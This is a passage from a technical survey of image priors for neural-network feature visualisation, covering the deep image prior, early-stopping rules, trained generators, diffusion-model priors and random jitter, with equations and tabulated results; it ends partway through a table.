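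The untrained network has an hourglass shape. Strided convolutions shrink the feature maps over several layers, and upsampling layers enlarge them again. Skip connections carry a few channels from each shrinking layer to the enlarging layer of the same size, so fine detail can bypass the narrow middle. Late in the optimisation, the energy sometimes jumps and the image blurs. When this happens, Ulyanov and colleagues restore the previous weights.

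A search takes several minutes per image, because every step runs two networks. Ulyanov and colleagues consider this too slow for most practical image restoration, where a network trained for the task is faster and better. Speed matters less in visualisation, which often needs only a few images.

### Why a network that can produce almost any image still regularises

The default network in the 2018 version has about 13 weights for every colour value in a 227 by 227 pixel image, so it can produce almost any image. It regularises because gradient descent reaches some images faster than others.

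Ulyanov and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting the network directly to four targets, with the squared distance to the target as the energy. The targets were a photograph, the same photograph with random noise added to each pixel, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The energy fell much faster for the first two than for the last two. The shuffled picture contains the same colours as the photograph, so the difference must come from their arrangement. They also fitted the network to a heavily compressed picture. After 2,400 steps the output showed most of the picture without the blocky compression artefacts, but after 50,000 steps the artefacts had returned.

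Shuffling the pixels also spreads a photograph's energy evenly over all frequencies, so the four curves don't show whether the network favours photographs in particular or smooth patterns in general. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, separated the two by adding smooth, low-frequency noise to two finely textured photographs. After 20 iterations the network had fitted the noise but not the texture, and after 500 it had fitted both. It never produced the clean photograph. The prior favours smooth patterns, so it helps only when the unwanted part of the image is finer than the wanted part.

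The number of optimisation steps matters more for some tasks than for others. In denoising, the energy is lowest at the noisy image itself, so the optimisation has to stop before reaching it. In feature inversion, the target features come from a clean photograph and many images match them, so the optimisation may end at a good image even if it runs to completion. Activation maximisation may have no end point, so the stopping time matters there too. In the 2020 version, Ulyanov and colleagues accordingly changed the penalty that expresses the prior. It is now zero only for images the network can produce with weights "not too far from random initialization", instead of for every image it can produce.

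Super-resolution, which reconstructs a large picture from a small one, is similar to feature inversion. The features are the pixels of the small picture, and many large pictures match them exactly. The table gives the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels for super-resolution over 14 test images. Each extra decibel means about 20 per cent less squared error.

| Method | Enlarged 4 times | Enlarged 8 times |
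|---|---|---|
| Pixel search, no regularisation | 24.93 | 22.56 |
| Total variation | 26.42 | 23.48 |
| Untrained network | 27.00 | 24.15 |
| LapSRN, a trained network | 28.13 | 24.35 |

The untrained network does better than total variation at both scales and comes close to the trained network at the larger one. These scores measure how well the prior fills in missing detail. They do not measure how well it resists patterns that fool a classifier, because shrinking a picture does not favour fine noise the way a classifier's features do.

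### Where the bias comes from

Chakrabarty and Maji fitted networks to a one-dimensional signal made of two sine waves with frequencies 5 and 50. A ten-layer convolutional network matched the low-frequency wave after 45 iterations and the high-frequency wave after 151. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, the network fitted both waves at the same rate, whatever its depth or width. Upsampling adds to the convolutional network's bias towards low frequencies because it smooths the grid while enlarging it.

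The same difference appeared in denoising. Over nine photographs, the best PSNR during the search averaged 27.5 for the convolutional network and about 20 for the fully connected ones. A coordinate network, which computes each pixel's colour from its position, reached 27.6. Like the convolutional network, it learns low frequencies first, so this frequency bias seems to matter more than convolution. *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2021) measured how well the output matched the target in each frequency band, and likewise found that the convolutional network learned low frequencies faster and better.

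A linear approximation connects this behaviour to preconditioning. Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, explain that the weights of a very wide network barely move during the search. The output is then approximately

$$f_\theta(z) \approx f_{\theta_0}(z) + J(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights and $J$ lists how fast each pixel changes with each weight. A gradient step on the weights changes the image by

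$$-\tau\, J J^{\top} \nabla E.$$

This is the same formula as for the Gaussian bumps, with $J$ in place of $B$. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$, called the neural tangent kernel, replaces the blur. The search builds up each of the kernel's eigenvectors, which are image patterns, at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. If the features are linear and the kernel is invertible, the earlier result for preconditioned descent applies, and the search ends at the exact match nearest to its starting image, as measured by the distance the kernel defines. Chakrabarty and Maji found that an untrained network's first output is already smooth, so there is little initial noise to preserve.

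The patterns also depend on the input $z$. When Arridge and colleagues reconstructed a scan of a walnut, the kernel's leading patterns looked more like the walnut with a rough first reconstruction as the input than with random noise. This is useful in medical imaging, but in feature inversion an input derived from the reference photograph would leak the photograph's content into the result.

The approximation holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, which almost all implementations use. It makes the preference for smooth patterns plausible but does not predict the image that a real search returns.

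### Dittmer's reading as a penalty

Dittmer and colleagues studied a network whose behaviour they could calculate exactly. Each of its layers performs one step of an algorithm that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|Bx - y\|^2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|x\|^2,$$

where $y$ is the data to match and the weights determine the matrix $B$. This is Tikhonov regularisation, another name for ridge regression. With enough layers, the output is the minimiser $x(B)$. The search then adjusts $B$ until $x(B)$ also fits the data under the true linear map $A$. Every change to the weights therefore changes a penalised energy, which the network itself minimises.

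The solution is simple when $B$ and $A$ act on the same set of patterns. Suppose $A$ multiplies a pattern by $\sigma$ and $B$ multiplies it by $\beta$. The network recovers the pattern by multiplying the data by $\beta/(\beta^2 + \alpha)$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$, whereas exact recovery requires $1/\sigma$. The network can therefore recover the whole pattern if $\sigma \ge 2\sqrt{\alpha}$, and at most a fraction $\sigma/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$ of it otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it can recover all of a pattern with $\sigma = 0.2$ and 10 per cent of one with $\sigma = 0.02$. Ordinary Tikhonov regularisation, with $B = A$, recovers 80 and 4 per cent of them respectively.

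In this model the architecture regularises even if the search runs to the end, because no choice of weights can amplify weak data without limit. But the fraction that passes depends only on $\sigma$, which measures how strongly the data respond to a pattern, so a fooling pattern that strongly excites the features would pass in full. The result therefore explains stability against measurement noise better than it explains a preference for natural-looking images. Dittmer and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their model and the original method. For example, the input $z$ has no effect on their solution, whereas changing it in a fitted hourglass network would change the image.

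### Architecture as a setting

When an untrained network acts as the prior, its architecture replaces the formula and weight of an explicit penalty. Ulyanov and colleagues tested three designs on photographs with real camera noise. Their hourglass network reached a PSNR of 41.95, a U-Net 35.05 and a ResNet 31.95. They suggest that the U-Net's wide skip connections let it fit noise too quickly, while the ResNet, which lacks such connections, fits everything too slowly. The best design also depends on the task. For filling in missing image regions, they found that deeper networks worked better and that skip connections were "highly detrimental".

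Depth and width also affect the frequency bias. In the sine-wave experiment, adding layers delayed the fast wave much more than the slow one, whereas adding channels reduced the gap. With 1,280 channels per layer, the network generally fitted the fast wave first. This is hard to reconcile with the linear theory, which becomes accurate only as networks grow wider.

A small enough network does not need early stopping. The deep decoder of Heckel and Hand, which Arridge and colleagues describe, has far fewer weights than the image has pixels. It alternates fixed upsampling with layers that only mix channels. A theorem bounds how much random noise a one-layer version can fit. With 16 channels, a starting grid of 16 by 16 and an output of 512 by 512 pixels, this version almost certainly cannot fit at least 89 per cent of the noise's energy. The deep decoder regularises by restricting the images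 the network can produce, but it also reproduces fine textures and complex structures poorly.

### Inverting AlexNet and VGG-19

Ulyanov and colleagues reconstructed one photograph from its features at eight layers of AlexNet, from the first convolution to the class scores. They ran 3,100 steps per layer and compared the results with those of Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty method and of a network that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to turn features back into images.

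They report that the untrained network gave much clearer images than the penalty, especially at the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, where the penalty still left noise but the untrained network's images were often interpretable. The trained inverter tended to produce blurred averages. They left out a later, better version of this inverter because they wanted to show what is possible without a training set. They also inverted all 19 layers of VGG-19, with 10,000 steps for each, and again saw an improvement over the penalty.

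The evidence for feature inversion in "Deep Image Prior" is all visual. "Deep Image Prior" reports no feature errors, no classification of the reconstructions by a second network and no judgements from a panel of viewers. A clearer image might match the features less closely. The baseline may also have been weak. The paper calls it total variation, but Mahendran and Vedaldi's method uses the quadratic penalty by default, which blurs edges.

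As Ulyanov and colleagues argue, their prior, like total variation, avoids the biases of a training set, but it can still add content. They suggest that convolutional networks tend to produce self-similar images because these networks apply the same filters everywhere. When they used a network to fill holes in photographs, it continued textures from the surrounding area. It could also add texture wherever the features leave part of an image undetermined. Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty flattens such areas, so viewers can see that information is missing, but they could mistake an untrained network's texture for detail that the features had preserved.

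### Activation maximisation

The 2020 version adds images that maximise class scores. Ulyanov and colleagues compared the untrained network with the penalty on AlexNet and VGG-16 for four classes (black swan, goose, frog and cheeseburger). On AlexNet, they found the untrained network's images more natural and easier to interpret, but they described the effect on VGG-16 as "not as clear". They also showed AlexNet images for 42 randomly selected classes, which guards against showing only the best results.

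There are again no scores to show how strongly the images excite their target neurons or whether another classifier recognises them. Every run used 3,100 steps, so the pictures do not show how much of the improvement depends on stopping at that point.

### Inversion from damaged features

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) used the deep image prior for a larger study of feature inversion. They wanted to know how far they could distort an image's features and still recover the image. They chose an untrained network because a trained generator might supply details from its own training data.

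They took 64 ImageNet photographs, added random noise to their features and ran 10,000 optimisation steps to find an image that matched the noisy features. They measured both the distortion of the features and the error in the images by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two lists of numbers. In the early layers of VGG19, noisy features at a distance of 0.7 from the clean ones still gave images within 0.1 of the original photographs. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features.

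The untrained network may have removed the noise by itself. To test this, Onoo and colleagues left out VGG19, added noise directly to the photographs and fitted the untrained network to the noisy photographs. The table shows the largest distortion from which they could still recover the image to within 0.1, which they call representation size.

| Where they added the noise | Representation size |
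|---|---|
| Pixels, without VGG19 | 0.32 |
| First convolution (conv1_1) | 0.81 |
| conv3_1 | 0.73 |
| conv4_1 | 0.40 |
| conv5_1 | 0.11 |

The prior alone tolerates noise with slightly higher variance than the photograph's, but the early layers tolerate far more. Onoo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. VGG19's first layer computes 64 numbers for each pixel from only three colour values, so a large part of the noise can cancel out.

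In another ablation they removed the untrained network and optimised the pixels directly. They present the results as pictures and curves, and conclude that their findings hold without the deep image prior. This supports their claim about VGG19 but gives little evidence of how well the prior regularises. An image can be within 0.1 of the original and still contain noise with 23 per cent of the original's variance, so a visibly noisy reconstruction would count as a success.

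The prior may have influenced another of their results. When the original images were noise instead of photographs, the representation size was zero at every layer of VGG19. Onoo and colleagues take this as a sign of how VGG19 treats unfamiliar images. But an untrained network is slow to produce noise regardless of the features it has to match, and the ablation with pixels covered only the photographs.

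The method also failed on CLIP, where reconstructions were unstable and often came out as a single uniform colour. Inverting one photograph from one VGG19 layer at ten noise levels, run in parallel, took about 20 minutes on a V100 graphics processor.

### Deciding when to stop

The best stopping point in restoration depends on the picture, the noise, the architecture and the optimiser, and nobody can measure the true error without the clean picture. Arridge and colleagues describe a widely used rule that tracks how much the output varies over a window of recent steps. The variation is large while the network learns the main structure, shrinks as the image settles, and should grow again when the network starts to fit noise. The rule stops the optimisation when the variation is smallest. This often works for denoising, but they warn that it can be "severely suboptimal" for medical scans.

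Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, treat stopping as a validation problem. Suppose one had two noisy copies of a picture, $y_1 = x + \eta_1$ and $y_2 = x + \eta_2$, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and fitted the network only to $y_1$. The output $\hat{x}_t$ after $t$ steps would then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac1n\|\hat{x}_t - y_2\|^2 = \tfrac1n\|\hat{x}_t - x\|^2 + \sigma^2,$$

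where $n$ is the number of pixels and the average is over the noise in $y_2$. The distance to the second copy differs from the true error only by a constant, so both are smallest at the same step.

Since a second copy rarely exists, Huang and colleagues make substitutes. For colour pictures, they compare one colour channel of the output with a similar channel of the noisy picture. For grey-scale pictures, they hide about 2 per cent of the pixels from the network and check its output at those pixels. A third rule adds extra output channels and trains the network to fit them to a copy with additional noise.

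In tests on four collections of photographs with three types of noise, the average loss compared with the best possible stopping point was 0.64 to 3.15 decibels for the variance rule, 0.16 to 0.71 for the colour rule, and 0.11 to 0.53 for the rule with extra channels. The variance rule did worst on city scenes full of fine structure, where it often stopped too early. *High-Resolution Image Reconstruction with Unsupervised Learning and Noisy Data* (2026) uses both hidden pixels and a moving variance to decide when to stop denoising images of ion beams.

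These rules do not apply directly to visualisation. The target features in ordinary inversion contain no measurement noise, and activation maximisation has no target image. One could withhold some of the target features during optimisation and check whether the resulting image matches them, but a fooling pattern might match them too.

### Adding a total variation penalty

Another way to limit overfitting is to add an explicit penalty to the energy. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Image Restoration using Total Variation Regularized Deep Image Prior*, minimise

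$$\|y - H f_\theta(z)\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(f_\theta(z)),$$

where $y$ is the damaged picture and $H$ describes the damage, such as a blur. They tested the method on denoising and deblurring, not on feature inversion. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, averaged over their 14 grey-scale test images.

| Noise in the picture | Total variation | Untrained network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
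| Heavy (5 dB) | 17.8 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| Light (25 dB) | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.9 |

Combining the untrained network with total variation gives better results than the network alone in both cases. With light noise, however, total variation alone is better still, perhaps because the network loses fine detail that the noise has left intact. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that scored best against the clean picture, so results in practice would probably be worse.

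If the network can produce any image, the combined energy has the same minimum value as total variation on pixels. A search that reached this minimum would return the ordinary total variation result. The gain under heavy noise therefore depends on the search not reaching this minimum, so the stopping time matters even with the penalty. Liu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps.

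## Trained generators as image parameterisations

The deep image prior favours smooth images solely because of its architecture. A generator trained on photographs has also learned what objects and scenes look like. To use one for visualisation, researchers keep its weights fixed and optimise its input code, so the search can reach only images the generator can produce. These generators came from an attempt to invert features without any search.

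### Predicting the average image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network $f$ that takes features as input and outputs an image. They computed the features $\Phi(x)$ of ImageNet photographs with AlexNet and adjusted the weights of $f$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - f(\Phi(x))\|^2.$$

Each AlexNet layer needed its own network. Once trained, the network inverts a photograph in a single pass of about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. It also needs no gradient from the features, so it can invert non-differentiable features.

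The squared error makes the output blurry. Many photographs can share the same features, and $f$ has to give one answer for all of them. If $m$ is their average, the expected error of an answer $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - f\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - m\|^2 + \|m - f\|^2,$$

which is smallest at $f = m$. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the expected pre-image. Suppose the features reveal an edge from black to white but leave ten equally likely positions for it. Every candidate image has a sharp edge, but their average is a ramp of ten steps.

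Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret blur in a reconstruction as a sign of what the layer discards. Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers lost only fine detail. Reconstructions from the class scores were blurry but kept the colours and rough positions of objects, which Mahendran and Vedaldi's sharper images had lost.

### Training a generator to draw sharp images

An average of pre-images need not be a pre-image itself. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with black and white zebra stripes. A uniform grey image is only half as far from the pattern, in pixel distance, as the same stripes shifted by one stripe width. They therefore trained a new generator $G$ with three losses:

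$$\lambda_{\text{feat}}\|C(G(\Phi)) - C(x)\|^2 \;-\; \lambda_{\text{adv}}\log D(G(\Phi)) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{img}}\|G(\Phi) - x\|^2.$$

The feature loss compares the features that a fixed network $C$, usually AlexNet up to its fifth convolution, extracts from the output and from the photograph. The adversarial loss uses a discriminator $D$, a network trained alongside the generator to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. This loss rewards the generator for images that $D$ classifies as real, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). The pixel loss is the earlier squared error.

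Removing only the adversarial loss made the images very noisy, because matching features alone does not prevent the usual noise. Removing only the feature loss gave sharp images, but they showed objects that were not in the photograph. The method still worked without the pixel loss, but training was less stable and the image borders had artefacts.

The table gives errors for inverting AlexNet's fc6 layer, as percentages of the average distance between two different photographs.

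| Method | Error in pixels | Error in features |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 80% | 19% |
| Generator, pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Generator, all three losses | 55% | 48% |

The generator trained on pixels comes closest to the original photograph, yet its features are almost as far from the target as those of an unrelated photograph, so its blurred average is not a useful pre-image. Training with all three losses narrows the gap, but the feature error is still two and a half times that of the search. A trained inverter predicts what the photograph probably looked like, which is a different task from finding an image with the target features.

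### Searching over the code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, combined the generator with a search. They took the version that inverts fc6 of CaffeNet, whose code $y$ is a list of 4,096 activations, and looked for the code that maximises

$$a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|,$$

where $a$ is the activation of the neuron under study and $\lambda = 0.005$. The gradient passes back through the studied network to the image, then through the generator to the code.

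They also limited each number in the code to between 0 and three standard deviations, measured on the codes of ImageNet photographs. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 activations pass through a rectifier. This bound improved the images substantially, probably because the generator's training does not constrain its output for codes far outside the usual range, just as a classifier's training does little to constrain its response to static. The method's regularisation is therefore mainly implicit, but it also applies an explicit penalty and a hard bound to the code instead of the pixels.

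As with an untrained network, a small gradient step changes the image by $\tau JJ^{\top}\nabla a$, but $J$ now has only one column for each number in the code. Each step can therefore move the image in at most 3 per cent of the independent directions available to a pixel search. These directions change many pixels together, such as the pixels of an object.

The results also depend on which layer supplies the code. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, whereas codes from fc6, a fully connected layer, gave coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area, so the search has to tune every area with no information about whether the picture should contain one robin or four. A fully connected layer represents the number, size and position of objects for the whole image.

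They chose the penalty weight, step size and number of steps by random search, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image excited its neuron and how recognisable it was.

### Neurons in other networks

The same generator also worked for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, a collection of photographs in 205 scene categories. It produced recognisable scenes although it was trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of pictures of single objects. The images were less sharp for a network that classifies human actions in video frames.

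Changing the architecture reduced image quality more. Quality fell from CaffeNet to GoogLeNet and again to ResNet-50, although both classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator may suit networks similar to the one whose features it learned to invert, or that gradients may weaken on the way through deeper networks. Under either explanation, a worse image does not imply a worse feature, so one cannot use the method to compare what different architectures have learned.

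For CaffeNet's inner neurons, the images mostly agreed with those from an earlier method based on total variation, and had more realistic colours and textures. Human and animal faces were an exception. In the scene network, the images suggested that a neuron for television screens also responds to people on the screen, which the people who labelled the neuron had missed.

### Plug-and-play generative networks

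Searches from different random codes tended to end at similar images. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all showed a close-up of a flower against green. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by adding a learned prior on the code and random noise. Writing $h$ for the code, each step is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(h_t) - h_t\big) + \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial \log C_c(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

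The prior term, with weight $\epsilon_1$, moves the code towards more typical codes. $R$ is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover a clean code from one with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For small $\sigma$, $(R(h) - h)/\sigma^2$ approximates the gradient of $\log p(h)$, where $p$ is the distribution of codes. For example, if the clean code is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate of it from the noisy value $h$ is $R(h) = h/(1+\sigma^2)$. Then $(R(h) - h)/\sigma^2 = -h/(1+\sigma^2)$, which tends to $-h$, the gradient of $\log p(h)$, as $\sigma$ shrinks.

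The class term, with weight $\epsilon_2$, raises the logarithm of the probability $C_c$ that the classifier assigns to class $c$. The gradient of the probability itself contains the probability as a factor, so it almost vanishes at the start of a search, when the class is still unlikely. Taking the logarithm removes this factor. Maximising the log probability also makes the image more specific than maximising the raw score, because an image that scores highly for "hartebeest" often scores highly for the similar antelope "impala" as well.

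The noise term, with standard deviation $\epsilon_3$, perturbs the code so that the search can move between kinds of image. With suitable weights, the rule approximates Langevin sampling, which draws images in proportion to their probability instead of finding the best one.

The method regularises both implicitly and explicitly. Searching over codes limits the reachable images, and the prior term is a descent step on the penalty $-\log p(h)$. Replacing the prior term with $-\lambda h$ and removing the noise gives essentially the earlier search with a penalty on the size of the code.

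Nguyen and colleagues tried the parts separately. A denoising autoencoder on pixels, without a generator, gave images that grew blurry and barely changed over hundreds of steps. A separate autoencoder on the codes made the search move faster but did not improve the images. The best version uses the generator itself to compute $R(h) = E(G(h))$, the fc6 activations that the original encoder $E$ gives for the generated image $G(h)$. If the generator cannot reproduce a code $h$ faithfully, $R(h)$ differs from $h$, and the prior term pulls $h$ towards $R(h)$.

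The weight of the prior, $\epsilon_1$, has to be small. With $\epsilon_1 = 0$, a search for "planetarium" stayed at one image. At $10^{-5}$ it moved from one planetarium to another, and at much larger values it produced generic images unrelated to the class.

The chosen settings make the sampling interpretation doubtful. Langevin sampling requires noise whose variance is twice the step size, so a step size of 1 requires a standard deviation of about 1.4. The best version uses $\epsilon_2 = 1$ and $\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$, so the noise is too small to have a noticeable effect. In practice the method is closer to optimisation with a learned penalty, and the variety must come mostly from the prior term and the different starting codes.

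A separate classifier recognised 59.6 per cent of the generated images, compared with 76.1 per cent of real photographs. The Inception Score was 60.6, and DeepInversion later achieved the same score without a generator by matching feature statistics. For a neuron that responds to faces, the method produced human faces, dog faces, masks and houses whose windows resemble eyes. Most of these would not have appeared if the search always ended at the same image.

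### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Since a denoiser gives the gradient of a log probability, one can add the gradient of a neuron's activation at each step, much as in the plug-and-play rule. Using many noise levels avoids the poor results that a single denoiser in pixel space gave in 2016.

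*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* derives what such a method should sample. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation. Among all distributions with a given average activation, the one that departs least from $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives a higher average activation and $-\log p$ takes the place of a hand-designed penalty.

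The most probable image under $q$ can be unlike almost every sample from $q$. For example, the quadratic smoothness penalty corresponds to a Gaussian model of photographs whose samples look like clouds but whose most probable image is uniform grey.

The algorithm, called EnergyDPS, repeats three operations at each noise level $i$:

1. The denoiser predicts the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$.
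2. The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step.
3. It adds a multiple of $\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$ to the result.

The gradient in the last operation passes back through the denoiser, so the prior affects it even before the next denoising step.

The experiments used DINOv3, a recent vision network, and visualised features from a sparse autoencoder variant instead of single neurons. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through its text prompt. The table gives averages over 100 random features, with each method's settings adjusted to reach similar activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM measure image quality automatically. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images.

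| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.92 |

The quality measures favour a model trained to produce photographs, so the human ratings are better evidence. But the ratings measure only whether the images share a clear concept, and a strong prior could supply one that the feature does not represent. The experiments do not test whether the raters' descriptions predict when the feature is active. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimisation.

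Steering through the prompt is closer to the deep generator approach, with the prompt taking the role of the code. *DEXTER* (2025) feeds a learnable prompt through CLIP's text encoder into a frozen Stable Diffusion model, then adjusts the prompt to maximise chosen neurons of a classifier. This search can reach only images that some prompt produces. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that many inner features have no good verbal description, which would explain why prompts work better for class neurons than for inner features.

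Neuroscientists have used the same sequence of priors. According to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, two teams used the generators described above to make images for neurons in living macaques, and some of the images resembled monkeys or nurses that the animals often saw. *NEvo* (2026), which extends synthesis to video, divides the gradient-based methods for brain-response models into those that use statistical constraints, GANs or diffusion models. Shinkle and Lescroart's Fourier images are an example of synthesis without a generator.

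*Diffusion Models for Computational Neuroimaging* (2025) describes BrainDiVE as perturbing each denoising step with gradients from a model that predicts brain activity. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used BrainDiVE with a newer prediction model to make 200 images for each group of brain regions. The categories in the images matched the regions' known preferences, although the figures show only the five images with the highest predicted response. The match is a check on the prediction model, since earlier experiments had established the preferences independently.

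*Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) reports that, even with a diffusion prior, guiding an image only so that the encoder assigns it the wanted value can produce inconsistent or unrealistic changes of category. The paper's method instead maximises the mutual information between the image and the neural variables, a stricter requirement that gave smoother transitions.

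### Separating the generator's contribution

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image made for a "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, one can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator has also learned that lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so the grass may come from the generator. *Feature Visualization* raises the general objection that learned priors give the most photorealistic images but may make it unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues accept this objection and add that a powerful prior may be more likely to produce misleading images.

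Even a perfectly accurate generator can add content that the neuron ignores. Suppose $m$ and $g$ measure the amount of lawn mower and grass in an image, and that in photographs they follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. A neuron responds only to the mower, so $s = m$. Multiplying this distribution by $e^{\beta s}$ shifts the mean of $m$ by $\beta$ and the mean of $g$ by $0.9\beta$, so the images contain almost as much grass as mower. For any linear neuron with weights $a$, the shift is $\beta\Sigma a$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of natural images. This is the formula for preconditioned ascent with $\Sigma$ as the filter. The learned prior therefore spreads the gradient to whatever usually appears in the same picture, much as a blur spreads it to neighbouring pixels.

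In feature inversion, a trained network can add content that the features lack. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted HOG, an older hand-designed feature that records edge directions, after converting the photographs to greyscale. The features contained no colour, yet the network produced skies, grass and trees in plausible colours, with occasional errors. For AlexNet's class scores, however, the colour came from the features. When they recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and blue, the colour of the reconstruction changed to match.

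The main defence of deep generators is an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. They altered the photographs for one network by cutting them into quarters and rearranging the pieces, for another by swapping colour channels, and for the third by blurring. With the same generator for all three networks, neurons for altered classes gave images with cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for ordinary classes gave mostly normal-looking images. The generator can therefore produce some things that were absent from its training data, and it does not impose a whole object, natural colours or sharp texture on every neuron's image.

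The supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* applies the same idea to composition. Images generated for "school bus" rarely showed a whole bus, and only 2 per cent of the training photographs in that class showed a standard view. When the experimenters moved the standard views from five such classes into new classes and retrained the network, the images generated for the new classes showed standard views, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows.

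These experiments show that large differences in what neurons have learned remain visible in images made with the generator. They do not test the lawn mower case, where the neuron does not respond to something that usually appears with its target. To test it, one could train one network on mowers with grass and another on mowers against varied backgrounds, then check whether grass disappears from the images generated for the second network.

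The supplement also describes a network trained on only a tenth of ImageNet, which classified 20.2 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4 per cent for one trained on the full dataset. The images generated for the weaker network were worse but still recognisable. The paper takes this as a sign that the generator is not overly specialised to well-trained networks, but it could equally mean that the generator supplies some of the structure that the weaker network lacks.

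A generator may be unable to produce the images a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues used a captioning network as the target and got poor images for "people" and "giraffe", which are not categories in the generator's training set. A poor image therefore does not show that the target network has failed to learn the concept.

High activation does not show which image details matter either. In one experiment, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* also guided the sampler with a CLIP score, which measured how well the image matched a fixed text. Across four images, the score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

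Optimising images for the same neuron with different generators can help show which features depend on the generator. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* did this for neurons in the visual system, using one generator that makes textures and another, BigGAN, that makes realistic objects. The resulting images often looked different but shared critical local features. Features that appear with both generators are better candidates for what the neuron responds to, although the generators can share a bias if their training photographs have the same correlations.

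The most convincing check on a finding from generated images is one that does not depend on anything the generator has learned. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches without birds, which suggested that the network relied on the branch. They confirmed this by editing the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch; the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

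## Random transformations and robust networks

A trained generator keeps noise out of the image but may add content of its own. Random transformations and adversarial training reduce noise without a generator. Neither fits the definition of explicit or implicit regularisation well, because random transformations, such as small shifts of the image, change the data term, and adversarial training changes the network under study.

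### Averaging over shifts

Let $g$ be a random transformation of the image and $D$ the data term. The search minimises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[D(g(x))\big],$$

so the image must give a low energy under all the likely transformations. In jitter, $g$ shifts the image by a few pixels. Computing the average exactly would take one run of the network for every possible shift, so each step draws a single shift $g_t$ and follows its gradient:

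$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tau\,\nabla_x D(g_t(x_t)).$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the gradient from one randomly drawn transformation is correct on average, and its errors largely cancel over many steps. Suppose each draw raises or lowers a pattern by one unit with equal probability. After 300 steps, the pattern's strength is typically about 17 units, compared with 300 for a pattern that every draw raises by one unit.

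In a row of 64 pixels with its ends joined, jitter lowers the average activation for a fine pattern more than for a coarse one. If a neuron's weights alternate between 1 and −1, an image with the same pattern gives an activation of 64. Shifting the image by one pixel reverses every sign and gives −64, so the average over the two positions is 0. If another neuron has weights of 1 on the left half and −1 on the right, the matching image gives 64 in place and 60 after the shift, an average of 62. Adding a rectifier after the alternating neuron changes its activations to 64 and 0, so jitter only halves the average activation for the fine pattern, to 32.

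For a linear activation, averaging over $n$ neighbouring shifts is the same as smoothing the gradient with a flat filter $n$ pixels wide.

| Stripes repeat every | Two shifts keep | Four shifts keep |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% | 0% |
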